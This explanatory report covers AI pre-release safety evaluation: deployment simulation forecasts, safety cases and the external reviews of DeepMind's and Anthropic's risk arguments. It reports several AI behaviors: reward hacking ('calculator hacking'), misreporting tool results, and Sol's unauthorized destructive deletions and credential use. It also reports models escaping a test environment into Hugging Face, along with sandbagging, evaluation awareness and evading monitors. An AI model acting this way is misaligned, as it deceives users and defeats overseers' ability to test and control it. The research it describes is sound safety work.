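Serious incidents are too rare, and companies disclose too few of them, to show clearly what launch checks can predict. Everyday misbehavior is easier to count because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces some of it all the time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well two kinds of pre-release test predicted the everyday misbehavior OpenAI later saw in ChatGPT. The first was a set of difficult prompts that the company already used in launch decisions. The second, deployment simulation, replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave in use.

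### How the method works

To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, for example, the researchers started with conversations that people had had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
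4. Add any important discoveries to the list, then freeze the graders, which are AI models with fixed instructions for spotting each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The last step is unusual for a launch test because it compares the result with what happens after release. A developer can't do this with a benchmark score, but it can measure how far a forecast of 12 cases per 100,000 replies was from the actual rate.

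Williams and colleagues measured the error as a ratio. If *r*₁ is the forecast and *r*₂ is the rate after release, the error is

max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁).

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both score 2, because each is wrong by a factor of two.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were mostly about forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly about dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

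The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they were completed after launch.

### Predicting which problems will get worse

OpenAI collects its difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly, so a model's failure rate on them is far higher than in normal use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable answers to about 18% of the difficult harassment prompts, while the rate estimated by replaying typical conversations was about 0.056%. The difficult prompts could still help forecast misbehavior if models that did worse on them also did worse after release.

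The difficult prompts often failed to predict whether misbehavior would become more or less common. They covered nine content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

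Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change three times, and the real rate changed each time. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10. It's fair to count extremism against the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change, but 13 comparisons are too few to measure the simulation's advantage precisely. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

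Another problem with the 92% figure is that nobody knows at launch which rates will change by 1.5-fold. People deciding on a release need to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the nine content categories, the simulation forecast 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold, and 10 went in the predicted direction. One of the two misses would have been falsely reassuring. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose by about a quarter.

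These results do not show whether tests of hacking or biology skills predict misuse, because the 54% applies only to difficult prompts about forbidden content.

### A simple guess did about as well overall

The simulation also forecasts how often each problem will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, so using the previous model's rates as the forecast could also have produced a good correlation.

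Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with the guess that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real results would be if it were right. For a forecast probability *p*, and *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation beat the simple guess in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave *p* = 0.66, which is no evidence of an overall improvement.

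Seven of the categories show why. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
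| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Stating "facts" that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. In the fourth row, the rate barely changed, so the simulation could only do worse than the simple guess. Overall, the simulation was closer than the simple guess in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

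Calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's overall deficit, and without it the two methods would have performed almost equally well. It still matters because a launch committee can tolerate many small errors more easily than an occasional 21-fold error, especially if it can't tell in advance which forecast will be far off.

The simulation did better against forecasts from the difficult prompts, which the researchers converted into rates using results from earlier models. It was closer in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers warn against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the prompts' forecasts after seeing the real results. Before the correction, *p* was 0.006. They also fixed a copying error that had made the guess of no change look worse. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which is a reason to trust their reporting.

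The same graders labeled the simulated and the real replies. If a grader misses some subtle kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, but not how much harm the flagged replies do to users.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The harm is small, though a user might wrongly believe the model had looked something up. The behavior was new, so OpenAI had no grader for it, which makes it a useful test of the method.

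Williams and colleagues audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before launch. The old conversations didn't need to contain any examples, because GPT-5.1 wrote the new replies and showed the behavior often enough for a large sample to include many cases. A set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave was unlikely to expose a fault those models didn't have.

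This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the audit after OpenAI already knew about the problem. They also regard one fairly common behavior as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, but this behavior was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It implied that calculator hacking had fallen from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate had risen to 35.2.

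To find out why, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations now matched the real ones, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come mainly from the test setup. That gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

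A developer can run this check before a launch by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and found a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, it would be wise to wait for the real rate before concluding that the problem is gone.

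### Using the forecasts at launch

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a similar percentage fall in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI decided that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. The increase may not have been real, because under OpenAI's statistical standard about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

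OpenAI has not always completed the fifth step. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but then changed its software so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. It said it would prioritize this comparison in future system cards. Until it does so routinely, outsiders' only detailed evidence of the forecasts' accuracy comes from the original study, which OpenAI ran on its own private data.

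Forecasting is harder for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If OpenAI let an unreleased model redo old tasks on live systems, the model might cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Instead, a second AI model simulates each tool's response. In early trials, an AI judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

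Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks and found that the model took actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. The similar results from simulation and monitoring are good evidence for the method, but some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, so the comparison is more of a cross-check than a forecast.

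OpenAI noted that such actions were still rare, advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks, and went ahead with a limited release. In July, Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had already seen milder examples of the same tendency, including one in which Sol used login credentials without permission. But a replay of everyday coding work can't forecast how severely a model will misbehave in a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards.

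### Does the model know it is being tested?

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, because the model sees the kind of message it would see after release. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were obvious clues. Most of the real conversations it misjudged seemed to involve users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

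Recognizing a math exam as an exam does no harm if the model does its best anyway, but recognizing a test of behavior matters more. The researchers therefore searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and found them in 1.2–26.8% of runs on alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. They also looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and found it in 62–76% of runs on alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

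OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this kind of awareness had influenced tests of models' alignment. Six months later, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in half of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

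Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated hacking exercise run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the setting is fake, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

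Simulations may be losing some of their advantage as models improve. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for seriously unwanted actions and Sol received 73, but Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra was just behaving well for a test, but doesn't rule it out, because Astra can leave important thoughts out of its written reasoning.

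### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

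Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same approach on a slightly different set of models. They found that replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But errors were about 37 times as large for six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about 3% of those in the replayed sample contained only a greeting.

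Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and the graders use that reasoning to spot some kinds of dishonesty. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the graders increased the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since it's hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

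Public data is therefore good enough for a rough independent check on an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI could compare the forecasts only with its own private data, so nobody outside the other AI companies can say how well this check works for their models.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Deployment simulation works best for problems that are common in everyday use. It might well have exposed the sycophancy of April 2025, which users noticed almost immediately, if the audit had looked for it. But sycophancy is not one of the study's 20 categories.

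Rare failures are another matter. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has a 9.5% chance of including it. The developer would therefore probably miss the failure and release the model, which would then produce it about 100 times in the first billion conversations.

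| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one in a million conversations | Expected number in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 10,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| Once in 10 million | 9.5% | 100 |
| Once in 100 million | 1% | 10 |

The audit would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the once-in-10-million failure. Even then, it would have to recognize a single bad reply among them. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

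The same arithmetic limits what the researchers can claim about new kinds of misbehavior. They audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. If they are right that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, they can rule out, with reasonable confidence, a new type that occurs more than about once in 35,000 conversations. A slightly rarer type could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

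Developers could improve their chances of finding rare failures by deliberately sampling risky conversations. Suppose the once-in-10-million failure happens only in the 1% of conversations that involve dangerous subjects. Within that group it occurs once in 100,000 conversations, so a million of them should include about ten examples, and the developer can multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. The method depends on knowing which conversations are risky, and it doesn't help if the failure requires a tool or an ability that earlier models didn't have. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, bypassed restrictions that had stopped its predecessors.

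Attackers are a further difficulty because they don't behave like a random sample of past users. An undiscovered jailbreak appears in no old conversations, but thousands of people may use it the day after someone posts it online. The study also left out temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has good reason to choose those settings. Developers still need red-teamers to search for jailbreaks, and capability tests to measure how much damage a successful attacker could do.

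Harm that builds up over a long conversation needs separate tests too. The simulation generates only one new reply, and the older model wrote all the replies before it. If a new model gradually draws a vulnerable user into a delusion, the replay misses most of that process. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were average rates across all users, which a small number of disastrous conversations would barely change. OpenAI also tests its models in long simulated conversations with users who show signs of distress. These tests are better suited to finding such cases, but they can't measure how common the cases are.

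## Safety cases and organized attempts to refute them

Replaying old conversations works for misbehavior that happens often enough to count, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model could sabotage its developer, because ordinary chats give the model few chances to try and a single success could be disastrous. For a risk like this, the developer has to reason from indirect evidence. A safety case lays out that reasoning openly in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

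In a safety case, the developer has to explain in writing why the evidence shows that the model is safe, so critics can challenge that reasoning. A system card can list good test scores without explaining why they show the model is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a strict version of the method. The developer states a top-level claim, such as "This software is reliable enough for a nuclear plant," and argues for it by breaking it into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test report. At every step, the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one. For example, an engineer who argues that a test procedure is sound because it avoids three possible faults also needs evidence that no other fault matters.

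A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case may fail. Suppose engineers claim that the program marking their software tests is accurate because it worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the old results no longer support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater. A failed test that the program marked as a pass would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself.

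The developer has to answer every defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, or recording the remaining doubt and consciously accepting it. The case is finished when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

Critics can also write a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a different team. That team has an easier task than the developer, since one strong defeater is enough.

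Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure compares the probability of seeing some evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)].

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a harmless model would fail a test of sabotage skills 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure scores 0.81 as evidence that the model is harmless. But if a dangerous model would fail 90% of the time, perhaps on purpose, a failure scores only 0.03.

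### How doubt adds up

A long argument can be weak even if every part of it looks strong. Suppose a safety case depends on five premises all being true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each one. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves about 23% doubt. If the reviewers don't know how the premises are related, they can add up the five 5% doubts to get the worst case, 25%. If all five premises would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the doubt would be only 5%.

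This 25% is the probability that at least one premise is false. The argument would then no longer prove its claim, but the claim could still be true, so 25% is not the probability of a disaster.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to part of an argument that a model posed no unacceptable hacking risk. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. The researchers thought such confidence would be very hard to reach for judgments about the future, and a complete case would have many more components.

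An argument is stronger if it can succeed in more than one way. Suppose either of two premises would be enough to support the conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being false. If they are independent, the probability that both are false is 4%. But if the same flaw would make both false, the probability is still 20%.

All of these figures depend on somebody's judgment of how likely each premise is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that every method could give implausible results. They prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" for most evidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, which is to count how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. This is simple, but resolving 19 out of 20 isn't enough if the remaining one invalidates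 the safety case.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals. This kind of argument only requires the developer to show that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage, which is easier than proving that its goals are good.

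In one branch of the case, DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a usable understanding of what it is and where it is running. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar stealth.

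The other branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If severe harm requires both and the model lacks one, it can't cause severe harm. This argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute the premises.

DeepMind supported the second branch with 5 stealth tests and 11 awareness tests. One stealth test requires the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces. Another requires it to word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. Most of the awareness tests require the model to notice that finishing a task requires changing a configuration file. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results for a preview version of the model. Across 50 trials, that version never succeeded on 8 of the 11 awareness tests and had low success rates on 3 of the 5 stealth tests.

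### What the outside reviewers found

Six people tried to refute this case, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, came out in April 2026. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. METR worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. Robin Bloomfield, a member of the team, helped to plan the review and had helped to invent the standard it used.

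The reviewers' most basic complaint was that the case never defines "severe harm." In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also couldn't tell which decision the safety case was meant to support. Google used the stealth and awareness tests to judge that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a capability threshold in its framework, and the model card cites the safety case. But a later version of the framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case may have helped justify the release or may have been a research exercise. The reviewers held it to the standard of a release decision, which is harsh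 if DeepMind never meant it to support one.

It was also unclear whether "internal" use meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake in code for a research experiment is much less dangerous than a mistake in an update to billions of phones.

| Premise | DeepMind's support | Reviewers' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people | A single bad change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight |
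| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus" | The research cited shows that awareness matters, but not that this is the minimum |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Five tests | Only two of the tests provide meaningful support |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | 11 tests | Nine of the tests check the same ability |

Two accidents were the reviewers' main evidence against the stealth premise. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a mistake got through the normal controls without any stealth and reached a system where it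 could do enormous damage.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a schemer, who would also need to know which change to make, could have caused the same damage on purpose. But CrowdStrike does contradict DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A model that could get one bad change approved might not need to hide its intentions for long.

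The reviewers rated the test results as moderate evidence for narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably find and remove hidden restrictions in tests like these, but as only weak evidence that the model lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. The tests mostly examined the model by itself. In a company, it would have tools, stored memories and instructions, any of which could give it information that it failed to work out in the tests. The reviewers counted 11 components in the whole system, including the people who supervise it, and DeepMind's tests covered one.

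DeepMind expected the case to extend only to immediate successors released within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. Awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the company was working to improve some of the abilities it had argued the model lacked.

The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted 10 of them in its paper. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that an AI can act faster than people can supervise it, and that a model might fail tests on purpose. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither resolved these problems nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

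The reviewers credited DeepMind with making this criticism possible. They called the tests thoughtful, praised their public release, and found the case "unusually explicit" about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They regarded the gaps as typical of the field. A company that publishes only scores and a reassuring sentence avoids a list of 20 defeaters because outsiders have so little to examine.

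### Three counter-cases

The reviewers' counter-case about testing combines six criticisms, including that the awareness tests were too narrow and that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. A model with a great deal of situational awareness might fail a test of it on purpose and get the same result as a model that lacks it. DeepMind had no method for ruling this out. The possibility of sandbagging also weakens the main strength of the safety case, which is that the model only has to lack one of two abilities for the case to hold. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were sandbagging, both sets of tests could be wrong for the same reason, so having two would add little protection.

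Another argument in the same counter-case is that no amount of testing from the outside could be enough for the most dangerous systems. Safety engineers may have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion realistic trials without a failure.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. AI agents can produce more work than people have time to check, and thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Supervisors also get tired, come to trust the system, and start ignoring alerts. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. An AI may also write part of the software that monitors it or evaluates its successors. The safety case describes "default oversight" only in general terms, so an outsider can't judge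 whether it would withstand these problems.

The last counter-case is that evidence about a model is incomplete without evidence about the company. A good test result may not apply after the next update, and the company has to make sure that the testing software works and that a manager under commercial pressure can't remove a safeguard. Airlines and nuclear operators have to show that they manage such things well. DeepMind may have had good procedures that it didn't publish, so this counter-case shows only that the published argument was incomplete, not that the company was careless.

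### Objections to the method

People who write a safety case for their own product usually want it to pass, and may not notice evidence against it. The standard remedy is to bring in outsiders, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" who don't work for the developer. But outsiders can be biased too. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which helps to find weaknesses but is a poor way to decide how much they matter. Someone who neither wrote the safety case nor tried to refute it should make that judgment.

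A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses to think. A British inquiry reached that conclusion about the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. AI makes this more likely because a company can now generate a coherent document that none of its staff understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker should have to show that they understand the case by explaining the argument, predicting what would happen if conditions changed, challenging weak points, and listing what they still don't understand.

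The researchers tried this on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's case, and the exercise led them to change both the system's design and the argument for it. They did not test whether the questions could distinguish a manager who understood the case from one who had memorized it. The proposal's value depends on this, and it would be fairly easy to test.

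The review of DeepMind's safety case was also slow. A single round of criticism took four person-months, and the review appeared about a year after the case, which DeepMind had expected to hold for four months. A company that releases a model every few weeks can't wait that long. But six people working full time could put in the same hours in about three weeks. Much of the work was also avoidable, because the reviewers had to reconstruct information that DeepMind could have supplied, such as a description of the system and the ways it might cause harm.

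Each reviewer began by reading the safety case alone and writing down any doubts. This step took the least effort of any part of the review and was one of the most productive. Between them, the reviewers spotted many of the problems that they later analyzed at length. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Any developer could spend a few days on this step before a launch, although reviewers with more experience in safety engineering and AI testing noticed more.

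The objection about black-box tests, which observe what a model does without examining how it works, is harder to answer. The reviewers want several kinds of evidence, including analysis of the model's internal workings and records from actual use. More variety would help, since different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a flaw. But nobody has shown that any combination would reduce the doubt about a frontier model to one in a billion. Under that standard, every case will fail and developers will have to stop releasing models. A developer that plans to release models anyway needs to state a less demanding standard and defend it.

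### What a gap in the argument predicts

The reviewers wrote that their counter-cases were meant to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm would occur. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been entirely harmless even if its safety case was weak, so finding gaps in the case was not the same as predicting an incident.

Bloomfield and Rushby's test for evidence also applies to reviews. Suppose reviewers would find serious gaps in every case for a dangerous model and in 95% of cases for harmless ones. Finding gaps would score only (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95), or about 0.03, as evidence that a model is dangerous. The 95% is invented, but the real figure may be high if the gaps in DeepMind's case are typical of the field. Reviews would be more informative if some developers wrote cases in which reviewers found no serious gaps.

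One part of the DeepMind review resembled a later incident. One route to harm the reviewers described was that an AI agent takes login credentials from a badly configured test environment and gains a foothold on outside systems. They judged this moderately plausible and thought it would require hacking skill and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness would be helpful but not necessary. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

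This supports asking outsiders how a system could cause harm, because the reviewers identified a realistic danger before it happened. But their warning was far from a forecast, since they were writing about a different company, gave no probability or date, and described many other routes to harm that have not led to a known incident. The break-in also doesn't refute DeepMind's claim about severe harm, since nobody has reported losses from it anywhere near $1 billion.

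### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for applying this method to frontier reinforcement learning runs, before a model is finished. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation for a training run covers three kinds of protection: training that discourages bad behavior, isolation of the model, and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the review that follows. Someone else on the team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The people responsible for the run have to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any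 of whom can veto the run.

These are stronger checks than the ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership approve a release without the participation of its safety advisers. The dissent report also makes criticism a normal part of the job. But its author is a colleague of the people it criticizes and may depend on them for a promotion. Outside reviewers don't have that problem. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the claims in a safety case, much more than DeepMind's reviewers had.

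A safety case can quickly become invalid, so under the guidelines OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its conclusions. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it announced them.

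How well a dissent report works will depend on whether staff feel free to write a harsh one. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way the company handled and discussed their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak as openly as before. That is one side of a dispute, but a researcher who believes them has a good reason to leave the most serious objection out of the report.

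## Outside review of a developer's overall risk

Outside reviewers can criticize a developer more freely than its own staff can, but they can't judge its risk without its private evidence. Since 2025, some AI developers have shared part of that evidence with outsiders and asked them to judge a broad question, such as whether the developer's models are likely to sabotage it. Such a review is a substantive check on the developer's whole argument.

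### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own against its developer's intentions and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this "sabotage risk" was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

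According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below a threshold for autonomy. The reviewers also interviewed key employees. Early on, METR had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions behind METR's judgment. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its evidence. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

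Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found that they were small, that Anthropic had marked all of them, and that they protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. Of the redacted material, only the details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from each other and from an earlier model mattered to METR's conclusions. Outside comment on redactions takes little effort, and it lets readers who can't see a passage at least learn whether it matters.

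METR assessed 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Anthropic relied on three of the claims throughout its argument:

| Claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | One of METR's objections |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Agreed | With very expensive scaffolding, it might reliably do hour-long software tasks |
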